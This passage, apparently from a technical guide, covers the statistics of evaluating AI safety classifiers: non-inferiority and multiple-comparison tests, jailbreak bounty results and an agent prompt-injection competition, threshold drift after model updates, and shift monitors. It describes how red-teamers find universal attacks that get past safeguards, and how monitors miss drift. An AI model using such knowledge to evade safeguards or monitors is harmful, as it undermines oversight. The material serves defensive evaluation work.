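*OSGuard*'s second experiment was too small to show whether its classifier made an agent safer. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran the agent on 45 tasks with and without the classifier checking its actions. The classifier turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run and halted one safe run. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, and the only two discordant tasks were those where the classifier prevented an unsafe completion. McNemar's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.5, and it can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant tasks. Simply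 rerunning the agent might also have changed a few results. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the small targeted improvement that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan describe from no effect.

### Showing that a cheaper classifier is not much worse

Operators often want to replace a classifier with a cheaper one that is about as safe. Suppose C, the cheaper classifier, catches 452 of the 500 prompts, with 24 prompts caught only by A and 16 only by C. The exact *p*-value is 0.27, so the difference isn't significant. But the 95% interval for C's shortfall in catch rate runs from −0.9 to 4.1 percentage points. If A's true miss rate is 8%, C's could be 12%, which would let through 50% more attacks. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so an operator who treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety has an incentive to test less.

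A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the shortfall is small. Before the test, the operator sets a margin, the largest loss they would accept. C passes only if the whole interval for its shortfall is below that margin. With a margin of 2 points, C fails. If C were truly as good as A and the two disagreed on 8% of prompts, the test would need about 1,600 independent prompts to give C an 80% chance of passing, or about 6,300 with a margin of 1 point.

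Medical researchers use these tests routinely. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could replace the second of two people who read each mammogram. The study set a margin of 5 points in advance for both sensitivity and specificity. Across 45,602 women, 723 of whom had cancer by the end of follow-up, sensitivity with AI was 1.2 points higher, with an interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 higher. Specificity was 0.3 points higher, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.6. Both intervals were within the margin, so the AI passed on both measures.

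The 5-point margin for specificity was very loose. Two human readers wrongly recalled 3.5% of women without cancer, so a 5-point loss would have more than doubled the false alarms. The result would have passed a much stricter margin. For a safety classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 5-point margin would permit about fifty times as many false alarms, so it makes more sense to limit the ratio of the two classifiers' false-positive rates.

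C should pass on both detection and false positives, because a looser threshold could otherwise improve detection by allowing more false positives. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* treats the positive and negative cases as two independent paired samples. Requiring C to pass both tests needs no correction for multiple testing, but it lowers the power. If a classifier that is truly as good has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

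### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten classifiers form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average. Young used the Bonferroni correction, which lowered the limit for each *p*-value to 0.05/45, or about 0.0011.

Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests *m*, the next with 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. It compares the *k*-th smallest *p*-value with 5% × *k*/*m*, finds the last one within its limit, and reports that difference and all those before it. For six rivals compared with A, the limits are:

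| *p*-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.017 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.21 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.60 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni finds one difference, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. B's result of 0.017 is significant only under the last.

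Holm's correction is appropriate for public claims that one classifier beats another. Controlling the false discovery rate is better when searching for harm categories where a new version may have got worse, because missing a real decline usually does more harm than rechecking a false one on fresh prompts.

The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the evaluators made, including those they leave out of the report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine language models on a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The tests were unpaired because only overall scores were public. Paired tests might have found some of those three gaps significant.

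### Picking the best of many versions

Developers often try many models, instructions and thresholds and report the best. Like the miss rate of the most successful attack template, the winner's score is then too high on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected excess for the best of *K* candidates as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ<sub>*K*</sub> is the average highest value among *K* draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten.

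Suppose ten versions of the invented classifier all have a true detection rate of 92%. If each were tested on its own 500 independent prompts, the highest measured rate would be 93.9% on average. If all ten were tested on the same 500 prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.6, about the same as for A and B, the highest would average 93.2%. Sharing prompts reduces the overestimate because an easy set helps every version equally.

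The problem remains when developers test one change at a time and keep only those that raise the score. Suppose a change actually lowers the detection rate by 1 point, and the measured difference has a standard error of 1 point. The change will still appear to help 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average about half a point.

Differences in tuning effort can also decide a comparison. Young tried seven sets of instructions on Google's ShieldGemma-2B, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a far wider spread than chance would produce with 1,445 prompts. The spread is also wider than the gap between fourth and eighth place in Young's main ranking, which was less than 8 points. A developer who picked the best of seven sets for one classifier and used the defaults for its rivals would be comparing tuning effort as well as classifiers.

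Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores, and chose the weight for each pair that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. A weight of 0 or 1 uses only one of the classifiers. If the search included those values, the tuned pair could never look worse on that test than its better member, even if combining them didn't help. The resulting bias is probably small for their best pair, because equal weights, which need no tuning, did almost as well. They also tested a weighted pair in new red-teaming as part of the final system.

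The most reliable remedy is a final test set that nobody uses until the developers have finalized the model, its instructions, its threshold and the planned comparison. For A and B, this set should contain enough new templates to give the statistical power the operator wants. A single planned comparison on it needs no correction, however many versions the developers tried earlier. If there is no such set, evaluators can adjust the winning score downwards, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does for leaderboards by resampling the benchmark.

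A test set can serve as a final test only until its results influence the classifier. If classifier B loses and its developers revise it and rerun the same test, they are tuning on the test set and need new prompts for the next comparison.

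## Treating red-teaming as an experiment

Even an unused test set contains only attacks that someone wrote in advance, whereas real attackers see what gets blocked and try something else. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to get harmful content past a safeguard. Developers often report the result as a rate, such as findings per thousand queries, but the statistics for fixed test sets don't directly apply to it.

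The invented classifier's evaluators chose all 500 prompts before the test, so the order didn't matter and the number of prompts didn't depend on the results. A red-teamer's hundredth attempt depends on the replies to the first 99, so the attempts aren't independent trials. Testers differ greatly in skill, and many stop when they find a flaw or decide they never will. Successes against a good safeguard are so rare that one talented tester can change a ranking.

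### Four systems and 21 findings

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, paying outside testers for attacks that got detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer.

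The older system used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and its replacement used one classifier for both. The next system had two stages, with a smaller classifier running first to save computation. The final system, described earlier, uses the main model's activations for its first stage.

If findings occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For *x* findings from an amount of effort *E*, the exact 95% interval for the rate is

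$$\frac{\chi^2_{0.025}(2x)}{2E}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{\chi^2_{0.975}(2x+2)}{2E}$$

where χ²<sub>*q*</sub>(*d*) is the value below which a share *q* of the chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom lies. The principle is the same as for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

| System | Findings | Queries | Findings per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
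| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues published the counts and rates. The intervals, and the *p*-values that follow, are new calculations from those counts.

To compare two systems, evaluators can take the total number of findings as given and ask how they divide. The older system and the single classifier had 15 findings between them, and the single classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both had the same true rate, each finding would have a 24.5% chance of being on the single classifier, which would give 3.7 findings on average. The chance of two or fewer is

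$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25$$

The same test gives one-sided *p*-values of 0.15 for the final system and 0.11 for the two-stage system, each compared with the older system. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 findings in 993,000 queries and a *p*-value of 0.045, but that *p*-value is unreliable if the grouping was chosen after seeing the results.

The counts alone therefore don't establish the ranking, but they don't show that the systems are equally strong either. The 95% interval for the ratio of the final system's rate to the older system's rate runs from less than 0.01 to 1.8. If the two measured rates were exactly right, a new comparison would need roughly a million queries on each system for an 80% chance of a significant result.

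These calculations also treat the findings as independent, which can understate the uncertainty. Suppose five testers made 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of the older system's 13 findings, and many others found nothing. Treating each tester as a cluster would roughly double the standard error of the total, from 3.6 to 7.1.

### The other evidence for the ranking

Cunningham and colleagues also consider universal attacks, which answer all eight questions at the required level, and how long they took to find. Testers found four against the older system and reported spending an average of 27 hours to find them. They found one against the single classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the final system. But at the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce only 1.1 universal attacks on average, and none about 32% of the time.

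They also point out that the final system's quickest finding took 30 hours, longer than the quickest finding for any of the other three systems. That comparison favours systems with few findings. If discovery times followed the same exponential distribution for every system, the quickest of 13 findings would take, on average, a thirteenth of the mean discovery time, while a single finding would take the full mean.

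Their comparison at matched refusal rates is stronger evidence. It used about 7,000 saved exchanges from human red-teaming, and the final design stopped more of these attacks than its larger classifier did alone. This supports the final design over the two-stage one, but the comparison didn't include the older system.

The campaigns also differed in more than the classifiers. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the single-classifier and two-stage systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. They also changed the rules partway through:

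| | Older and single-classifier systems | Two-stage and final systems |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Original eight | Four of the eight replaced |
| Access | Paid for with credits | Used no credits |
| Bounty | Lower maximum | Up to $35,000, with more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones |
| Help for testers | Target questions | Also the earlier questions and their marking schemes |

Free access probably lowered the number of findings per query, because testers had less reason to ration their attempts. The marking schemes and larger bounties probably raised it. Nobody can tell from the totals which effect was larger. Only two comparisons are between systems tested under the same rules, and neither shows a clear difference. The *p*-value is 0.25 for the older system against the single classifier and 0.51 for the two-stage system against the final one.

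### Assigning testers at random

A better experiment would recruit all the testers first and then assign them to systems at random. On average, random assignment balances the groups' skill, motivation and prior knowledge, including differences nobody has measured. With a small group, evaluators can rank testers by past results, pair those of similar skill and randomise within each pair.

Everything else should be the same for every group: the guarded model, the questions, the bounty, the dates and the instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that even the wording of the instructions affects how often attacks succeed. They used a language model as the attacker and kept its method fixed while varying the instructions over 22,500 attacks on five open models. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples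 and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. Human testers may react differently, but giving every group the same text takes no extra work.

A public competition on hijacking AI agents used part of this design. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant saw the models under random false names, and the default model was effectively random. But participants could switch models freely, so effort was uneven, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. With so many attempts, sampling noise can't explain a range that wide, but differences in who attacked which model could explain some of the smaller gaps.

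When testers have chosen their own targets, evaluators can adjust for skill afterwards. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) did this for about 300 testers by giving each one a separate baseline, known as a random intercept. For counts of findings, a similar model is

$$\log \mathbb{E}[X_{ij}]=\log E_{ij}+\beta_j+u_i$$

where *X<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of findings by tester *i* on system *j*, *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the effort, β<sub>*j*</sub> is the system's weakness and *u<sub>i</sub>* is the tester's skill. The model can't correct for a tester who saves their best ideas for the system that looks easiest.

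Having each tester attack both systems removes differences in skill from the comparison, but what testers learn on one system helps them on the other. Evaluators who do this should randomise the order of the systems and report the first round separately. Testers who share ideas aren't independent, so each team should count as one cluster and work on one system.

Evaluators also have to decide who counts as a tester before they assign anyone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests dropping contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the team strong and motivated. Doing this during a comparison would remove mostly people who had found nothing, and more of them from the group testing the stronger system.

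### Measuring effort and deciding when to stop

The choice of denominator can change an attack success rate severalfold. In the agent competition, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Automated tools cause a similar problem, since a script can send thousands of queries in the time a person takes to write a few.

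Evaluators should therefore record both queries and hours. For Anthropic's final system, one finding in an estimated 1,736 hours is a rate of 0.6 per thousand hours, with an interval of 0.01 to 3.2. Cunningham and colleagues estimated total hours from activity logs, but testers reported their own discovery times, so the totals and the discovery times aren't directly comparable.

The rule for which queries count should not depend on the system's behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. But a stricter classifier puts more users above 5%, which raises its query count and lowers its apparent rate of findings per query. Counting every query from every assigned tester avoids this problem.

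A stopping rule also affects the estimate. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and a tester stops at the first success after *N* attempts, then 1/*N* averages 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. Evaluators who stop after a fixed number of successes *r* can use an unbiased estimate instead:

$$\hat p=\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

The bias is small when *r* is large. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 testers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of computing effort until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The study reports the average number of attempts per success, which is unbiased under this stopping rule if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

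Deciding when to stop testing by looking at the results makes a false conclusion more likely. A developer who tests for a difference after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05, has about a 19% chance of declaring a difference between equally strong systems. Restarting a 100-hour test after every fix has a similar effect. If testers find a flaw every 50 hours on average and the fixes don't help, each 100-hour run still has a 14% chance of finding none, so a developer who keeps restarting will eventually get a clean run.

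The simplest rule is to give each tester a fixed number of hours and have them continue after a finding. With this rule, evaluators need to decide in advance when two findings count as different. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one word changed would still count as a new success.

### Time to the first finding

The time a tester takes to find a first successful attack is often more useful than the total number of findings, because it doesn't depend on how many variations the tester submits. But some testers never find one. Their times are censored, which means evaluators know only that the first finding would have taken longer than the time the tester spent.

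Say 40 testers are divided at random between the invented classifier, A, and its possible replacement, B, with 40 hours each:

| | Found an attack | Average time for those who did | Found nothing in 40 hours | Total hours before a first finding or the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 18 hours | 10 | 580 |
| B | 4 of 20 | 16 hours | 16 | 704 |

Dividing the total hours by the number of findings gives one finding per 58 hours for A and one per 176 for B, so B appears three times as hard to break. B looks weaker if evaluators average only the successful testers' times, but that average contains very little information here. When findings are rare and occur at a constant rate, it will be close to half the time limit for any system.

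If the rate changes as testers learn, a Kaplan–Meier curve is better. It estimates the share of testers who would still have found nothing by time *t*:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In the Kaplan–Meier estimate, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of testers who make their first finding at time *t<sub>i</sub>*, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number who were still trying just before then. A log-rank test compares two Kaplan–Meier curves. Both methods assume that testers who quit early would have been as likely to succeed as those who continued. This is doubtful if people quit because they are making no progress, so evaluators should pay testers for the full time and record why anyone leaves.

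Even a 2.5-fold difference is hard to confirm with 40 testers. If 10 of 20 testers succeed in one group and 4 of 20 in the other, Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables of counts, gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.10.

With one tester per system, a comparison of attack times is very uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute reports that an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal attack on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. If both times came from exponential distributions, the 95% interval for the ratio of the average times would run from about 1 to 1,600. The institute has better evidence that the second system was stronger, because a publicly known attack worked on the first but the second required a new one.

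Clymer and colleagues recommend recording more than the first success. For each tester, they plot the cumulative number of harmful requests fulfilled against time. Testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the evaluators add the time a real attacker would need to get around the ban, which they estimate in a separate experiment.

### Replaying findings on every system

Once the campaigns end, evaluators can try every successful attack on every system. This takes less work than finding new attacks, and it gives paired results that don't depend on how much effort went into attacking each system. In the o1-preview study, researchers tried each level's 20 successful prompts on the other four levels, so each level faced 80 attacks developed against other levels.

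The direction in which attacks transfer can help show which system is more robust. CAISI, a US government centre that helped analyse the agent competition, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Replaying Anthropic's 21 findings on all four classifier systems, with the same guarded model and questions, would test the systems' ranking much better than the counts do.

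A failed replay is weak evidence of safety, because the tester designed the attack for a different system and might need only a small change to make it work. Evaluators should therefore test every system with attacks from every campaign and report the results separately for each campaign. They should also replay each attack several times if the system's replies vary, and treat attacks by the same tester as a cluster.

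### Guidance from government institutes

NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends giving red teams a clearly defined task, a measure of success chosen in advance and incentives to succeed. Under the draft, developers should compare the team's skill, time and resources with those of a real attacker, and make the task easier if the team has less. They should document all of these with the results.

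The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. It counts red-teaming as one kind of evidence and recommends that third parties either collect the evidence or assess it.

NIST's red-teaming recommendations are mainly about whether a capable team can break a safeguard, and one successful attack is enough to show that it can. They don't include random assignment or intervals, which are needed to compare two safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, and calls for standard reporting of how easily people can bypass them.

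### What zero findings support

If testers find nothing after effort *E*, the upper bound on the rate at which they find attacks is about 3/*E* (the rule of three). For universal attacks on Anthropic's final system, the bound is one per 66,000 queries, or one per 580 hours of similar testing. This assumes a constant rate, which is hard to defend when testers learn as they go.

Counting testers instead of hours avoids that assumption. If 30 testers each work independently on the invented classifier for 40 hours and none succeeds, the upper bound on the share of such testers who would succeed in 40 hours is 9.5%. Among 1,000 attackers of the same skill, up to 95 could still get through, and one of them could share the attack with everyone else. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 testers, all failing, and the bound still wouldn't cover someone who spends 400 hours.

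The bound also applies only to attackers with skills, tools and access similar to the testers'. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal attack on the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal attacks on every system it has tested.

A useful report of zero findings therefore states who tried, for how long and at what cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that its testers found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but found one for less than $300 on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,000 is a censored cost, since it reflects only what that team's methods achieved, and a better method could be much cheaper.

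## Checking that the threshold still holds after deployment

A classifier's false-positive rate can be within its limit at release and well over it a few months later, even if nobody changes the threshold. Users start asking about new things, attackers switch methods, and developers replace the model that the classifier protects. Operators can test a threshold on real traffic before it affects anyone, but they have to keep testing it after it takes effect.

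### Shadow deployment and the flag rate

In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores real traffic and the operator records which prompts it flags without acting on the flags. If an older classifier is already running, the operator can compare the two on the same prompts and label only those on which they disagree. Those labels show how many more or fewer harmful prompts the new classifier catches, and how many more or fewer false alarms it raises. A shadow deployment can't show how people would respond to the new classifier's blocks, for example by rewording a request and trying again.

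The easiest thing to measure is the flag rate *R*, the share of all prompts that the classifier flags. It is the denominator of the precision formula, with prevalence π, detection rate *D* and false-positive rate *F*:

$$R=\pi D+(1-\pi)F,\qquad R-F=\pi(D-F)$$

Subtracting *F* from both sides of the first equation gives the second. The flag rate is therefore an upper limit on the false-positive rate whenever the classifier flags harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. The gap between the two rates can't exceed the prevalence, so the limit is close when harmful prompts are much rarer than false alarms. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented classifier has a false-positive rate of 1% and a flag rate of 1.09%. At 0.9, the rates are 0.1% and 0.18%, so the limit is nearly twice the true value.

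Labelling a random sample of flagged prompts makes it possible to estimate the false-positive rate rather than only put a limit on it. If a share *P* of them are harmful, the false-positive rate is *R*(1 − *P*)/(1 − π), and 1 − π is practically 1. At a threshold of 0.7, where most flags are false alarms, 300 labels would estimate the invented classifier's false-positive rate to within about 3.5% of its value.

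Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Its false-positive rate on that traffic was therefore at most 0.05%, and lower if many of the flagged queries were harmful.

A threshold set on a public dataset can give a different flag rate in production, as happened with two of Anthropic's earlier systems. Anthropic set both the older system and the single classifier that replaced it to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but in production the older system flagged 0.073% of queries and the single classifier flagged 0.038%. WildChat probably contains a higher share of prompts that these classifiers score as suspicious than Anthropic's traffic does. The rate fell much further for the single classifier, so one correction factor could not have predicted both production rates.

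### What moves the flag rate

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several places where drift can start after release, including the prompts, the model, its tools and the policy on refusals. For a safety classifier, what matters is which term of the flag-rate equation changes. The table shows three possible changes to a million prompts from the invented traffic, with the threshold fixed at 0.7:

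| Change | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flags | Precision | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 1% | 10,910 | 8.4% | 80 |
| Prevalence triples to 0.3% | 92% | 1% | 12,730 | 21.7% | 240 |
| Harmless users ask about more sensitive topics | 92% | 2% | 20,900 | 4.4% | 80 |
| Attackers adopt a method that works better | 50% | 1% | 10,490 | 4.8% | 500 |

A change in prevalence affects neither error rate, while a change in harmless traffic shifts the false-positive rate and a change in attacks shifts the detection rate. The new attack method does the most damage but has the smallest effect on the flag rate, lowering it by less than 4%. Ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends could easily hide a drop that small, so a steady flag rate is poor evidence that the classifier still catches attacks.

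A rise in flags also has more than one possible cause. If harmless users have started writing prompts that score higher, raising the threshold is reasonable. If harmful prompts have become more common, raising the threshold lets more of them through. Labeling a sample of the flagged prompts distinguishes the two cases, because precision falls in the first and rises in the second.

### Model updates under a fixed threshold

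Some classifiers, such as the first stage of Anthropic's final system, read the main model's internal activations. When developers update the main model, its activations change, so the same classifier can give the same prompt a different score.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, released in November 2026, measured this with simple linear classifiers on open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then swapped in another public version of the model and left the classifier and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for 18 cases in total.

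The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced its base version. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case and changed by no more than that in any other. The false-positive rate fell by more than half when one chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the previous one. The detection rate also dropped in that case, from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

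Eight of the ten rises were in the first group of nine cases, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. The other two were in the second group, where most updates went from one chat model to another. The groups also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the kind of update may not be why the first group had more rises.

Checks based on AUROC missed all of this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) treats a classifier as stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. None of the 18 cases met either criterion.

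Most of the change comes from the mean and spread of the harmless scores. Suppose they have mean μ<sub>0</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>0</sub> before the update, and μ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub> after it. If the distribution keeps its shape, a score of *x* becomes

$$x'=\mu_1+(x-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

If harmful and harmless scores shift in the same way, every prompt keeps its rank and the AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can change a lot. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the mean then rises by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate goes from 1% to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows by 20%, the rate reaches 6.4%.

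The researchers used this formula to reconstruct the new false-positive rates from the old scores and the new means and spreads. On the second group of updates, which they measured at several depths in each network, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of 63 tests. This fell to 77.3% in the 22 tests where the rate had really changed. Using the mean without the spread gave 73.0% for all 63 tests and 40.9% for those 22.

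The same idea provides a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold *T*, scores them with the updated model, and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

$$\text{estimated ratio}=\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

where Φ̄(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve above *z*. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The researchers compared it with other checks in 156 tests on the first group of updates, again at several depths:

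| Check | Caught, when the rate had doubled or halved | Cleared, when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after the update. It raises many needless alarms because it responds to changes anywhere in the distribution, including far below the threshold. Counting did about as well as the bell-curve formula even with only 1,000 stored prompts, about ten of which scored above the original threshold. With a larger stored set, counting is the better choice because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

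The operator can repair the threshold by resetting it from the stored prompts' new scores. In the first group of updates, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the case with the largest rise, the classifier caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% with the reset threshold.

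Resetting the threshold from unlabelled live traffic is riskier. One method chooses the threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the detection rate fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%. Both rates fell because, under the flag-rate equation, the threshold has to rise if *R* stays fixed while the harmful share grows.

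Another kind of repair maps the new activations back onto the old ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports that this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, judged by AUROC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold. In the frozen-threshold study, one version of this mapping left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. The operator therefore still has to set the threshold after a repair that restores the ranking.

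Operators who retrain often can make recalibration part of every release. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes how to convert each new version's scores to a fixed scale, using only harmless items. A converted score of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%, so systems that use the scores can keep their thresholds from one release to the next. On 139,315 held-out legitimate credit-card transactions, the 0.1% threshold flagged 0.1005%. That test covered one fraud detector and one split of the data, so it shows that the conversion is accurate but doesn't test it across real releases.

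### Detecting a shift as it happens

Traffic can change without notice, so some monitors track the scores continuously. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them exceeds a set level. Leong chose that level by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

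The experiment covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift, including paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts that mix languages and machine-optimised attacks. Combining these with two window sizes and 20 random repetitions gave 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones.

The monitor raised an alarm in every stream with a shift. Leong counted an alarm as a detection only if it came after the shift began and there was no alarm in a matching stream without a shift. By this standard, the monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of streams. With the 100-score window, valid alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift. The delay depended on both the classifier and the type of shift. For Meta's Llama Guard 3, it was 28 prompts for the machine-optimised attacks and 94 for mixed languages.

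These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the streams went from no harmful prompts to almost all harmful prompts, which is unlikely in real traffic. In a simulation where harmful prompts arrived at a constant low rate, the monitor detected 80% of the shifts only once harmful prompts made up 20% of traffic. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. Tripling the prevalence in the invented traffic would raise the share of harmful prompts by only 0.2 percentage points.

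False alarms are the other difficulty. Depending on the classifier, between 2.0% and 9.5% of the quiet 500-prompt streams triggered one. At a million prompts a day, that would mean roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations, all harmless, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

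Leong also tested a way to adapt after an alarm, using a conformal method that gives each prompt a set of plausible labels: harmful, harmless or both. The set is meant to include the true label 90% of the time. After a shift, the method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. The weights come from a second model trained to tell old prompts from new ones.

For three of the four classifiers, this second model separated the old and new prompts perfectly. Every calibration example then got the same minimum weight, so the adjustment did almost nothing. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers helped. On a collection of real attacks, the share of sets containing the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma. But the theory behind the weights assumes that similar prompts keep the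 same labels, and here the calibration examples were all harmless while the shifted ones were all labelled harmful. After an alarm, labelling a fresh sample is safer than relying on this adjustment.

### Checking every week without extra false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single test, not for a series of repeated tests. Suppose an operator draws 500 random harmless prompts each week and tests whether the false-positive rate is above 1%. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm if the classifier flags ten or more prompts. A classifier with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 3.1% chance of triggering a false alarm each week and an 81% chance of triggering at least one in a year.

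*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the same effect in a monitor for model judges. An ordinary test repeated at every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of drift-free streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A test designed for continuous checking raised one in about 3%.

Alpha spending is the simplest correction. The operator sets a total chance of a false alarm, such as 5% a year, and divides it among the planned tests. With equal shares, each of the 52 weekly tests gets about 0.1%, and the alarm requires 14 flags.

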